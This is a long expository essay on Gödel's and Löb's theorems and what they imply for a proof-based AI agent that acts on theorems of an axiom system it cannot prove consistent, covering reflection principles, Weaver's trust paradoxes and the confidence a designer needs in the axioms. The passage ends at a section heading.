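# Building an AI Reasoner on Axioms It Cannot Prove Consistent

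## What can a formal theory not prove about itself?

In 1931, Kurt Gödel announced his second incompleteness theorem: a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Logicians have mostly discussed the theorem as a fact about the foundations of mathematics, but it also matters to anyone who wants to build a machine that reasons from axioms and acts on its conclusions. Such a machine is only as reliable as its axioms. The theorem rules out the most obvious safeguard, having the machine prove its axioms consistent before it starts work, so the builder needs some other reason to believe they are consistent.

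### Theories and proofs

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further sentences from them. A program must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each line is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier lines, so a program can check it without understanding its subject. The theory's theorems are the sentences that have proofs.

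The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* lists seven basic axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, such as "zero is not the successor of any number" and "x + 0 = x". These seven form a very weak theory called Robinson arithmetic, or Q. PA adds the induction scheme, which says that if 0 has a property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every number has it. The scheme gives one axiom for each formula that can express a property, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a mechanical procedure can check whether a given sentence is one of them. ZFC, the standard set theory, is much stronger than PA and suffices for all ordinary mathematics.

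A theory T is consistent if it does not prove both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence of its language, including "0 = 1". T is therefore consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1.

### Putting proofs into arithmetic

PA is about numbers, so Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers so that PA could express statements about proofs. Each symbol of the language gets a number, and a formula, which is a sequence of symbols, becomes a sequence of numbers. Elementary number theory can pack that sequence into a single number, for example by using the entries as exponents of successive primes. The sequence 3, 1, 4 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁴ = 15,000, and factorising 15,000 gives the sequence back. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a code number too. Computers similarly store text and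 programs as binary numbers.

Checking a proof now amounts to a calculation. There is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code y. For any two particular numbers, T can prove or refute the formula by calculation. "T proves A" becomes "there is a number x such that Prf(x, code of A)". Logicians abbreviate this sentence as $\Box_T A$, or $\Box A$ when the theory is clear.

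$\Box A$ means that a search for a proof of A in T succeeds. If T proves A, the proof has a code number that T can verify, so T also proves $\Box A$. But if T does not prove A, the search runs forever, and no finite calculation establishes that it will.

### Consistency, soundness and reflection

The symbol ⊥ stands for the sentence 0 = 1. The arithmetical sentence Con(T) is $\neg\Box\bot$, which means that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If T is consistent, it can prove separately that 0 is not the code of such a proof, that 1 is not, and so on for every number, but Gödel showed that it cannot prove the single general statement Con(T).

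Soundness asks for more than consistency: everything T proves should be true. T cannot express this about itself in one sentence, because by a theorem of Alfred Tarski's no formula in the language of a consistent theory of this kind can define truth for that language. The usual substitute is a scheme with one instance for each sentence A, the reflection principle:

$$\Box A \to A$$

In words, the scheme is that if T proves A, then A. (A uniform version covers all numerical instances of a formula at once: for every n, if T proves A(n), then A(n).) When A is the contradiction 0 = 1, written ⊥, the scheme becomes $\Box\bot \to \bot$, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is refutable, this is equivalent to $\neg\Box\bot$, which is Con(T).

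1-consistency is stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness. It is the reflection principle restricted to sentences of the form "this search eventually finds something", where a program can check each candidate.

### The two theorems and their conditions

Both theorems need T to have axioms that a program can recognise, and enough arithmetic to represent the operation of inserting a formula's own code number into that formula. They also need the box to satisfy three conditions, which David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first formulated in 1939 and Martin Löb later streamlined. The lecture-notes chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* states them as follows:

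- P1. If T proves A, then T proves $\Box A$.
- P2. T proves $\Box(A \to B) \to (\Box A \to \Box B)$. Given a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A, one gets a proof of B by joining the two and adding a line.
- P3. T proves $\Box A \to \Box\Box A$. This is P1 again, but now as a theorem of T.

For PA, P1 and P2 are easy to verify. P3 takes about a dozen pages of tedious work, because the argument for P1 has to be carried out inside PA. The theorems can now be stated briefly.

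- Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T).
- Löb's theorem: for any sentence A, if T proves $\Box A \to A$, then T proves A.

The standard proofs need something like primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory between Q and PA in strength. Kennedy (2025), in *Notes to Kurt Gödel*, considers it an open question whether Q itself has a version of Gödel's theorem in which the unprovable sentence properly means that Q is consistent. This gap is of little use to someone building a reasoner, because Q, which lacks induction, cannot even prove that x + y = y + x for all numbers.

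The conditions on the box matter as much as the conditions on the theory T. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant of the box that counts a proof of A only if no proof of not-A has a smaller code. If T is consistent, this variant picks out exactly the same theorems as the ordinary box, yet T proves the "consistency" sentence built from the variant. Gödel's theorem is about consistency expressed with the ordinary box.

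### Löb's proof

Gödel had worked with a sentence that is provably equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is provably equivalent to its own provability. Löb's *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) showed that it does. Löb's first version dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and a referee, who was Henkin according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggested the general theorem.

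The idea behind the proof is easiest to see in a paradox that Löb added at the end of his paper. Let A be any sentence, and let B be the sentence "If this sentence is ..." Suppose B is true. Then what B states holds, so A is true. This shows that if B is true, then A is true, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is true, whatever A was. The proof of Löb's theorem follows the same steps with "provable" in place of "true". Unlike truth, provability can be expressed by a formula in arithmetic, and the result is a theorem rather than an absurdity.

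The proof also requires the diagonal lemma: for any formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that T proves "D if and only if F(code of D)". Suppose that T proves $\Box A \to A$ for a particular sentence A. Then T proves each formula below.

1. $S \leftrightarrow (\Box S \to A)$. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S that is provably equivalent to "if T proves S, then A".
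2. $\Box(S \to (\Box S \to A))$. The left-to-right half of step 1 is a theorem, so by P1 T also proves that it is provable.
3. $\Box S \to \Box(\Box S \to A)$. By P2, a proof of S would yield a proof of "if T proves S, then A".
4. $\Box S \to (\Box\Box S \to \Box A)$. P2 again, this time on the inner implication: given a proof of S, a proof that S is provable would yield a proof of A.
5. $\Box S \to \Box\Box S$. This is P3: if S is provable, then it is provable that S is provable.
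6. $\Box S \to \Box A$. Steps 4 and 5 together: a proof of S would yield a proof of A.
7. $\Box S \to A$. Here, and only here, the supposition comes in. If S is provable then A is provable, and if A is provable then A.
8. $S$. Step 7 is the right-hand side of step 1, so T proves S.
9. $\Box S$. T has a proof of S, so by P1 it proves that S is provable.
10. $A$. This follows from steps 7 and 9.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose T proves Con(T), that is, $\neg\Box\bot$. By ordinary logic, T then proves $\Box\bot \to \bot$, which is reflection for the sentence ⊥, so by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥. A theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is therefore inconsistent.

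T proves Löb's theorem in the form $\Box(\Box A \to A) \to \Box A$. A well-known misreading, which Eliezer Yudkowsky set as a puzzle in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem*, drops the outer boxes and gives $(\Box A \to A) \to A$. By propositional logic, this implies $\neg\Box A \to A$, so every unprovable sentence would be true. For example, 2 = 1 would be true because there is no proof of it. The mistake is at step 9, which applies P1 to S from step 8. P1 applies only to theorems, and if $\Box A \to A$ is merely assumed, S rests on that assumption and is not a theorem.

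### How little reflection a theory can prove

If T proves A, it also proves $\Box A \to A$, since a conditional with a provable consequent is provable. By Löb's theorem, these are the only instances of reflection that T proves, and they are of no use as guarantees because T already proves A. Graham Priest, in an essay for Inference (2021), points out that this is odd, because every instance of the scheme is true if the axioms are sound.

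Goodstein's theorem states that every sequence of numbers formed by a certain rule eventually reaches 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by methods that go beyond PA, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove it. It follows that PA cannot even prove the conditional "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds", although this conditional is true because Goodstein's theorem is true.

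A consistent T also cannot prove of any sentence that it is unprovable in T. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so if there is even one that T does not prove, T is consistent. This argument can be formalized in T, so a proof in T that some sentence is unprovable in T would give a proof of Con(T), which a consistent T cannot prove.

### Consistent and still wrong

Even if the builder could be certain that the theory is consistent, it might still prove falsehoods. An example is PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA), which states that some number is the code of a PA-proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, but adding it does not create a contradiction. If it did, PA would refute the axiom and therefore prove Con(PA), which a consistent PA cannot do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

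But if PA is consistent, the new axiom is false, and the enlarged theory proves that a certain search succeeds when it never will. For each particular number, the theory also proves that this number is not the code being searched for. No contradiction follows, because a finite proof cannot go through all the numbers. The theory even proves its own inconsistency, since every PA-proof is also a proof in the enlarged theory, yet it is consistent. A machine that reasons in this theory and starts any search the theory proves to be finite would search for a contradiction in PA forever, and its reasoning would never reveal an error.

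The falsehood here has the form "this search eventually finds something", so the theory is consistent but not 1-consistent. However, a consistent theory that contains at least Q cannot prove a false statement of the form "every number passes this test" if a program can carry out the test. If some number n failed the test, the theory could also prove by calculation that n fails, and would be inconsistent.

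### Why a self-proof would not have helped

A proof of Con(T) in T would give no reason to trust T, so Gödel's theorem does not deprive us of a useful guarantee. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including Con(T), which means that such a proof would exist even if doubts about T were justified. If T meets the conditions above, the proof would show that T is inconsistent.

The more serious limit is on what theories can prove about one another. David Hilbert had hoped to secure strong theories such as ZFC by proving them consistent in a much weaker theory that treats proofs as finite strings of symbols. But ZFC cannot prove Con(ZFC), so no theory whose theorems are all provable in ZFC can prove it either. A stronger theory can, but its axioms assume even more than ZFC's, so the proof will hardly reassure someone who doubts ZFC.

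The theorem concerns only what can be derived in T. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, it does not rule out a conclusive argument for T's consistency by other means. *The Unprovability of Consistency* quotes a 1951 lecture in which Gödel concluded that anyone who perceives with certainty that some axioms are correct is equally certain that they are consistent, and so has an insight that cannot be derived from the axioms. We can add that insight as a new axiom, but the stronger theory cannot prove its own consistency either.

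So the builder has to assume something that the theory T cannot prove, and how much to assume depends on which theorems the machine will act on. Consistency is enough for universal theorems, such as "no input drives this controller past its limit", provided a program can check each input. Trusting a theorem that a search or computation will finish requires 1-consistency, and trusting more complex theorems requires soundness for sentences of their form. The builder needs these assumptions to infer A from "T proves A", but the machine's proofs don't use them as premises. For example, PA's proof that there is no largest prime doesn't use Con(PA), and a checker can verify the proof without settling whether PA is consistent.

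## Can a reasoner act on its theorems without proving that its axioms are sound?

A machine can act on a proof without settling whether the theory behind it is consistent, much as a checker can verify one. The machine needs a rule that links proofs to actions, but the rule does not have to mention consistency.

### The action rule

Suppose a designer picks a goal G for a machine, or agent, and a base theory T whose theorems the agent will act on. T contains arithmetic and some axioms about the agent's surroundings, including what each available action brings about. The agent has a single condition for acting, called the action rule. It does b only if T proves that b achieves G, and without such a proof it does nothing. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) uses this rule.

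For example, suppose an agent can write numbers into two registers, which are storage slots in a computer. It scores 20 points if the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, 0 if it does nothing, and −1000 if it writes any other numbers. A guess would need a better than 98% chance of being right to beat doing nothing, so it makes sense to insist on a proof.

The agent searches through the proofs in T until it reaches one that starts from the axiom that writing 2 and 6 leaves 2 and 6 in the registers, and continues with the calculations 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. The agent's proof checker confirms that every line is an axiom or follows by a rule. The last line states that writing 2 and 6 achieves the goal, so the agent writes 2 and 6 and scores 20 points. The proof doesn't mention provability, and the program never requires a proof of Con(T).

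The belief that T is sound comes in when the designer argues that the agent will do well:

1. If the agent does b, then T proves that b achieves G.
2. If T proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G.
3. Therefore, if the agent does b, then b achieves G.

Anyone who reads the program can confirm line 1. Line 2 is an instance of the reflection principle, and by Löb's theorem T can prove it only if T already proves that b achieves G. The designer has to believe line 2 on other grounds, but the agent never uses it. In the register example, line 2 needs only true axioms about the registers and the consistency of T, because a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic cannot prove a wrong sum or product.

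### Rules and premises

One might object that an agent that acts on T's theorems relies on T's soundness, and so should establish it first. Lewis Carroll showed where demands of this kind lead in a dialogue that he published in the journal *Mind* in 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the two characters discuss a step from Euclid, which runs roughly as follows:

- A. If two things are both equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
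- B. Two sides of this triangle are both equal to a third thing.
- Z. The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, because it has not yet accepted C, "if A and B are true, then Z is true". When Achilles asks it to accept C, it does, but then it asks why it should infer Z from A, B and C. Achilles has to add D, "if A, B and C are true, then Z is true", and then E. Each new premise raises the same question, so the list never ends.

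According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the dialogue received no response in Carroll's lifetime, although philosophers of logic now consider it a classic. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* draws the usual lesson that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer means learning to do something.

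This applies to programs too. A proof checker contains code that accepts B as the next line if A and "if A then B" are already in the proof. Adding this rule as an axiom could not replace the code, because the checker would still need code to apply the axiom. The action rule is also code that the agent runs. If the agent had to prove "whatever T proves is true" before acting, it would need a theory to prove this in, and by the same standard it would first have to prove that theory sound.

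The comparison with Carroll is imperfect. His sentence C is a logical truth, so adding it to a theory gives no new theorems, whereas adding the reflection principle for T to T gives new ones, including Con(T). So although Carroll's regress explains how an agent can use a theory without asserting that the theory is reliable, it does not show that the assertion would be redundant.

### Trusting a theory and trusting oneself

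Yudkowsky's essay *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* (August 2008) compares two ways of extending PA with an assertion of soundness. PA+1 adds the axiom "if PA proves A, then A" for each sentence A. Self-PA instead adds the axiom "if Self-PA proves A, then A" for each sentence A. If PA is sound, all the axioms of PA+1 are true. Self-PA, however, is inconsistent, because Löb's theorem implies that a theory extending PA proves A whenever it proves "if this theory proves A, then A". Self-PA therefore proves every sentence.

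The diagonal lemma allows a theory's axioms to mention the theory they belong to. For example, there is a sentence Φ that PA proves equivalent to Con(PA + Φ), the statement that PA + Φ is consistent. PA + Φ therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky compares PA+1 to a pocket calculator that predicts what another calculator will display, and Self-PA to one that predicts its own display. The first can simulate the transistors of a calculator that is working out 2 + 3, and both will arrive at 5. But if a calculator is designed to display whatever it will itself display when a user presses "2 + 3", any answer fits the design, even 54. Yudkowsky concludes that one should trust a thought because trustworthy rules produced it, not because one happens to think it. The action rule fits this advice, since the agent acts on b only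 when it has a specific proof about b.

This leaves open why the designer should trust the rules. Yudkowsky had addressed this question in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (July 2008). If every belief needs a justification, and every justification needs another, the chain seems to either go on forever or stop at something unjustified. His answer is to keep examining our assumptions, including those behind the examination itself, with the best reasoning we currently have. We have no other reasoning to use, and even a decision to trust a computer program instead would be our own. He contrasts this with picking an assumption and refusing to examine it further.

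Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone could reason without some starting assumptions. Suppose you have drawn 3 red and 6 white balls from an urn. If the maker of the urn chose the probability of red uniformly at random, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with 10 balls of each colour, the chance is 7/11. You need some prior belief about the urn to predict the next ball from the draws. You also cannot argue a rock into accepting anything, and Yudkowsky suspects that a listener who, like Carroll's Tortoise, does not already go from A and "if A then B" to B may be impossible to persuade too.

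To show that this is different from arguing in a circle, Yudkowsky describes a sheet of paper with two sentences on it: everything on this sheet is true, and a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nothing connects the sheet with helium, so it could only be right by coincidence. Human brains are connected with the world, since natural selection would have eliminated brains that expected the opposite of whatever had usually happened. But he relies on common sense, rather than an exact test, to tell good loops from bad ones. His argument also helps the designer much more than the agent. A designer can count PA's track record in its favour, whereas the action rule lets the agent act only on proofs in T.

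### What the agent has to do without

The action rule works well when the agent reasons about registers, but not when it has to reason about proofs. If you show the agent a proof of A, it accepts A and can then prove "if T proves A, then A" for that particular A. But it cannot prove beforehand that every proof you might show it will have a true conclusion.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes four situations in which this matters, most of them adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In each, a sentence A licenses some action, meaning that the agent may take the action once it has proved A. The agent seems to have every reason to act, but it has not proved A.

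Suppose the agent builds an assistant that searches for proofs in T, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The agent knows how the assistant works, so it concludes that T proves A, but it cannot go on to conclude A. To accept A, it has to get the entire proof from the assistant and check it line by line, even though it knows in advance that the proof will pass. Weaver calls this the paradox of naturalistic trust, because the agent fails to trust a reasoner in its own environment.

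The agent can have the same difficulty with itself, a case Weaver calls reflective trust. It might find a short proof that a certain algorithm would eventually write out a proof of A, even though the proof of A is astronomically long. The agent has then proved that A is provable, but it can never act on A because it can never produce the proof of A itself.

Both problems can be easily fixed by changing the program so that whenever a proof of A permits an action, a proof of $\Box A$ permits it too. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the change adds no axiom to T, which still does not prove $\Box A \to A$ in general.

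The repair requires the designer to assume more. Suppose the register agent uses PA + ¬Con(PA) for its arithmetic. Under the original action rule, the agent still writes 2 and 6, because this theory is consistent if PA is. But the theory also proves its own inconsistency, and hence proves that it proves every sentence, including "writing 3 and 5 achieves the goal". The new rule therefore permits the agent to write 3 and 5, which loses 1000 points. The designer can exclude such cases by assuming that T is 1-consistent. $\Box A$ means that a search for a proof of A succeeds, so if a 1-consistent theory proves $\Box A$, a proof of A exists.

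The new rule does not help when the agent needs a general claim. Suppose the action requires "for every n, A(n)", and the agent has proved "for every n, T proves A(n)". Each instance has its own proof, but there may be no single proof of the general claim. In symbols, the agent has $\forall n\,\Box A(n)$, but the new rule requires $\Box\,\forall n\,A(n)$. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether one could design T so that it always proves the general claim in this situation, a property that Weaver calls reflective coherence.

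No consistent theory of the kind that Gödel's theorem covers has this property. Weaver shows this with an argument that also appears in a 1962 paper by the logician Solomon Feferman. Let A(n) be the sentence "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that every instance is provable, by the following reasoning. For any number n, if n is not the code of such a proof, a finite calculation confirms it, so T proves A(n). If it is, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). But "for every n, A(n)" is Con(T), which T cannot prove. The agent therefore cannot get what it needs through more computation, as it could with the very long proof.

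Weaver's remaining case is disjunctive trust, in a formulation he owes to Cameron Freer. The agent has proved "A, or T proves A", and the action is fine in either case. But a classical theory can prove "P or Q" without proving either one, so the agent may be unable to prove A or to prove that T proves A. Con(T) is an example. T proves "Con(T), or T proves Con(T)", since an inconsistent T would prove everything. However, a consistent T does not prove Con(T), and a 1-consistent T does not prove $\Box$Con(T), the statement that T proves Con(T), because then it would have to prove Con(T). Adding more boxes does not help, for the same reason.

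The designer could move the agent to a stronger theory that contains uniform reflection for T, much as PA+1 contains a simpler form of reflection for PA. In that theory, "A, or T proves A" implies A, and "for every n, T proves A(n)" implies that A(n) holds for every n. But the agent now produces proofs in the stronger theory, and if its assistant reports that a statement has such a proof, the agent again cannot infer the statement. Weaver finds the same difficulty with adding a truth predicate. The theory becomes inconsistent if the predicate applies to sentences that contain it, so it has to be restricted to the old sentences, and then it covers only the old proofs.

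A cruder idea is to have the agent delete every "T proves that" from a theorem and act on what remains. "A, or T proves A" would become "A, or A", which is equivalent to A, as we wanted. But deletion can turn a true statement into a false one. Weaver points out that PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting "PA proves" from both places leaves "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which amounts to saying that PA is inconsistent.

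Löb's theorem gives an even worse result. Deleting every box from its formal version, $\Box(\Box A \to A) \to \Box A$, leaves $(A \to A) \to A$, which is logically equivalent to A. An agent that followed this policy could treat any sentence as proved, including the one about writing 3 and 5. Weaver's solution adds a predicate for "assertible", with its own logic, and lets the agent act on A when it has proved that A is assertible.

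### Is such an agent irrational?

A mathematician who accepted every proof in PA that she read, but would not agree that such proofs have true conclusions, would seem irrational. The agent is in much the same position. One can reply that only its statements are defective, since it accepts the right proofs and takes the right actions. The register agent would not score more points if it could also prove that T is sound.

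A discussion under the forum post *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* tests this reply with the example of an AI that knows its environment completely. The AI bases its decisions on a deduction engine, which proves mathematical statements, and is considering replacing the engine with a generator of pseudo-random answers to save energy. Ideally, the engine would prove that its own answers are worth the energy. But by Löb's theorem, it can prove "if the engine proves Y, then Y is true" only when it proves Y anyway.

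A commenter answered that the AI needs no such proof. It can keep its engine because it can deduce that random answers would lead to random decisions, which would hardly ever be the best ones. On this view, the AI's trust in its engine lies in how the engine determines its decisions.

The author was not convinced, and described a choice between two boxes. The engine concludes that opening box A yields a nickel and opening box B is fatal, so the AI opens A. Now suppose the AI first considers whether to use the engine or guess. To show that the engine is useful, the AI would have to prove "if the engine concludes that A is better, then A is better", and an engine that could prove this would immediately conclude that A is better, regardless of what is in the boxes. The commenter then asked why the AI may simply deduce consequences when it chooses between boxes, but must first prove that deduction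 is useful when it chooses between deducing and guessing.

The commenter is right that the action rule doesn't require the AI to prove that its axioms are sound. However, the AI cannot always deduce the consequences of keeping its engine. If the boxes are already in front of it, it can run the engine, see that the engine picks A, and check that A is better, but by then it has already spent the energy. If it has to decide before it knows what the boxes will be, it can predict only that the engine will pick the box that the engine proves to be better. To infer that this box will in fact be better, the AI needs reflection. Knowing that guessing is bad isn't enough, because the AI also has to know that the engine does better than guessing.

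The defence therefore works for the register agent, which only needs proofs it already has, but not when a decision depends on proofs the agent hasn't seen. The missing theorem then changes what the agent does: it ignores a report from a good assistant, or has no grounds for keeping a good deduction engine. In *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, Yudkowsky had already remarked in passing that this could be an issue for self-modifying AIs, which would have to trust a proof system just like their own.

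But it seems too harsh to call the agent irrational. In the situations that Weaver describes, an agent that keeps to the original action rule passes up good actions but takes no bad ones. In the register example, it scores 0 where it could have scored 20, but it never scores −1000. It also has no consistent way to prove what the critic wants proved. If its theory contained reflection for its own proofs, as Self-PA does, the theory would prove that writing 3 and 5 achieves the goal, and the action rule would allow the agent to write them. The forum post expresses the hope that an agent could at least hold that its conclusions are probably true, but doesn't explain how such probabilities would work.

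## What must the designer assume, and what happens if the assumption is false?

Under the action rule, the designer must justify one belief, which is that if T proves an action achieves the goal, then it does. How strong this assumption is depends on the theorems the agent acts on. The designer has to assume very little about T to trust its proof of a sum, but may have to assume a great deal to trust its proof of what a program will do over an unlimited time.

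### Which claims need which assumption

If T is consistent, then any claim it proves of the form "this never happens", such as "the signalling program never sends two trains onto the same track", is true. If there were a counterexample, a calculation in T would verify it and contradict T's proof of the claim.

The designer must assume at least that T is consistent, because an inconsistent T proves every claim of this form, including the false ones. According to *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023), even a very weak arithmetic can prove that Con(T) is equivalent to the reflection principle restricted to such claims.

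To trust a proof that "this search will succeed", the designer must assume that T is 1-consistent. Consistency is not enough, because PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, yet it proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed. T cannot define truth for its whole language, but it can define truth for search claims, and *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) uses this to state the reflection principle for all such claims in a single sentence.

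If T is 1-consistent and proves "the server answers every request", that claim is also true. T then also proves, for each particular request, that the search for an answer succeeds. Each of these is a search claim, so 1-consistency ensures that they are all true, which makes the general claim true. Alan Turing called statements of this form number-theoretic theorems in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), and showed that each is equivalent to the statement that a certain machine goes on printing figures forever.

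A harder case is "the learning program eventually settles on one answer", meaning there is a time after which the answer never changes. Confirming any particular time would require watching the program forever. Even a 1-consistent theory can prove false claims of this form. If PA is sound, one example is PA with the false axiom "PA is not 1-consistent", which states that PA proves that some search will succeed when it never does.

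The designer therefore needs a further assumption, 2-consistency. A theory is 1-consistent if it stays consistent when we add every true "this never happens" claim, and 2-consistent if it stays consistent when we add every true claim like the one about the server. The definition continues in the same way for 3, 4 and so on. *The Reduction Property Revisited* (2019) explains that each restricted form of reflection is equivalent to one of these stronger notions of consistency.

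| Kind of claim | Practical example | What the designer must assume about T |
|---|---|---|
| A finite calculation has this result | The numbers in the two registers add up to 8 | Consistency |
| This never happens | The signalling program never sends two trains onto the same track | Consistency |
| This search will succeed | The recovery program will find a key that opens the file | 1-consistency |
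| Every search of this kind will succeed | The server answers every request | 1-consistency |
| From some point on, nothing changes | The learning program settles on one answer | 2-consistency |
| More complex claims | Some setting makes the learning program settle on every data file | Soundness for claims of that form (here 4-consistency) |

The table covers only the arithmetic. If T also has axioms about trains or registers, those must also be true, and no form of consistency guarantees that they are.

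Designers can often assume less about the axioms by including explicit time limits in the claims they want proved. A finite calculation can check the claim "the recovery program finds a key within a million steps." The claim "the server answers every request of length x within x² steps" means that no request ever exceeds its limit, and a program can check this for each request. To trust a proof of either claim, the designer only needs to assume that the axioms are consistent.

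### What goes wrong

If T is inconsistent, it proves some sentence A and also not-A. From A we get "A or B", where B is any sentence, and from "A or B" and not-A we get B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) calls a logic explosive if any contradiction entails every conclusion. If B is "writing 3 and 5 achieves the goal", the action rule permits the register agent to write 3 and 5 and lose 1000 points, and since B could be any sentence, the rule permits every other action too.

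The agent's action depends on the order in which it searches proofs. If it checks shorter proofs first, it will soon find the correct proof about 2 and 6, and may never reach a contradiction that takes ten thousand lines to derive.

Searching for proofs of attractive conclusions is more dangerous. Suppose an agent first looks for a proof of the best outcome it can describe, say "this action scores a million points", and tries the next best when it runs out of time. If no action scores a million points, a sound theory has no proof that one does, and the agent moves on. An inconsistent theory does have such a proof. Because the agent tries the best outcomes first, it starts with the conclusions that are too good to be true, which it can prove only if the theory is faulty.

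A contradiction can also be too long for anyone to find. The logician Harvey Friedman found a true statement about finite trees that PA can prove, but only with a proof whose number of symbols is at least a tower of a thousand 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). Adding the negation of this statement to PA makes the theory inconsistent, but the shortest known contradiction is about as long as that proof, so no agent could ever write it down. Yet the new axiom is a false claim of the form "this never happens", and the agent could act on it from the start. The proof that a consistent theory's claims of this form are true is still correct, but it puts no limit on how long the shortest contradiction can be when such a claim is false.

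A theory that is consistent but not 1-consistent fails differently, by proving that some program will halt when it never does. Suppose an agent that reasons with such a theory, T, has lost a password and can either run a recovery program or ask the owner. T falsely proves that the program will find the password, so the agent runs it and waits. However many steps pass without a result, T still proves that the program will succeed. No observation contradicts T, so the agent never asks the owner. A time limit would prevent this, but the designer has to build it into the program or the action rule, because T gives the agent no reason to stop.

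### How confident does the designer have to be?

In the register example, the right action scores 20 points, doing nothing scores 0 and the wrong action scores −1000. Let p be the designer's confidence that T meets the assumption its use requires, and suppose the worst outcome follows if it does not. Acting is then better than doing nothing if

$$20p - 1000(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1000}{1020} \approx 0.980.$$

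At 99.9% confidence, acting is worth 18.98 points on average. At 97% it is worth −10.6, so the designer should switch the agent off. The confidence needed depends on the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. If the wrong action lost a million points, the designer would need more than 99.998% confidence, and such a precise figure for the consistency of ZFC would be hard to justify.

A faulty theory need not always lead to the worst outcome. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) is unsound, but its sums and products are correct if PA is consistent. If a faulty theory would lead to the wrong action only one time in ten, the required confidence falls to about 80%. However, the designer has little basis for that estimate, and the fault is more likely to affect the actions of an agent that searches for attractive conclusions.

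When an agent takes five hundred actions, the risks are correlated because all its proofs rely on the same theory. If gains and losses add up, the threshold stays at 98%, but the losses may all occur together. A designer who minds one enormous loss more than many small ones should set a higher threshold.

### Adding the assumption as an axiom

A designer who believes Con(T) can add it to T. One benefit, which Gödel pointed out in 1936, is shorter proofs. Consider the sentence "PA cannot prove this sentence in fewer than a googolplex symbols" (a googolplex is $10^{10^{100}}$). If PA had such a short proof, the sentence would be false and PA could disprove it by checking the proof, so PA would be inconsistent. Hence if PA is consistent, the sentence is true. PA can also prove it by checking every shorter string of symbols, but that proof takes at least a googolplex symbols. With Con(PA) as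 an axiom, the argument above becomes a proof short enough for a computer to store.

Some theorems that PA cannot prove, such as Goodstein's theorem, remain unprovable in PA + Con(PA). The lengths of Goodstein sequences grow faster than any function that PA can prove is defined for every number, and this is still the case after adding true axioms of the form "this never happens", such as Con(PA).

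Uniform reflection for PA does prove Goodstein's theorem. For each starting number n, PA can prove that the sequence from n reaches 0, and PA can also prove that such a proof exists for every n. Weaver described this situation, in which the agent has a proof that every instance is provable but no proof of the general claim. Uniform reflection turns "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0" into "for every n, the sequence from n reaches 0", which is the theorem.

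Adding a consistency axiom can also make a consistent theory inconsistent. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, but it proves its own inconsistency, so a designer who believed it consistent and added that belief as an axiom would make it inconsistent. An agent using the original theory could wait forever for a search to finish, but with the new axiom it could do anything. Adding Con(T) is safe if T is 1-consistent.

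Let $T_1$ be T + Con(T). If $T_1$ is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove Con($T_1$). Adding Con($T_1$) as an axiom gives $T_2$, which cannot prove Con($T_2$) if it is consistent, and so on. If T is 1-consistent, each theory in the sequence is strictly stronger than the one before, as *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes. At every stage the agent can prove that its earlier theories are consistent, but not that its current one is.

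We cannot replace the whole sequence with one axiom, "this very theory is consistent". A commenter on the forum post *paraconsistent tiling agents very early draft* calls the resulting theory BAD and defines it as BAD = PA + Con(BAD). BAD proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. The proof of Löb's theorem, with 0 = 1 for A, yields a contradiction short enough for an agent to find. The axioms in the sequence $T_1$, $T_2$, ... avoid this because each is about a theory that was fully defined before we added the axiom.

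### Can the sequence continue past infinity?

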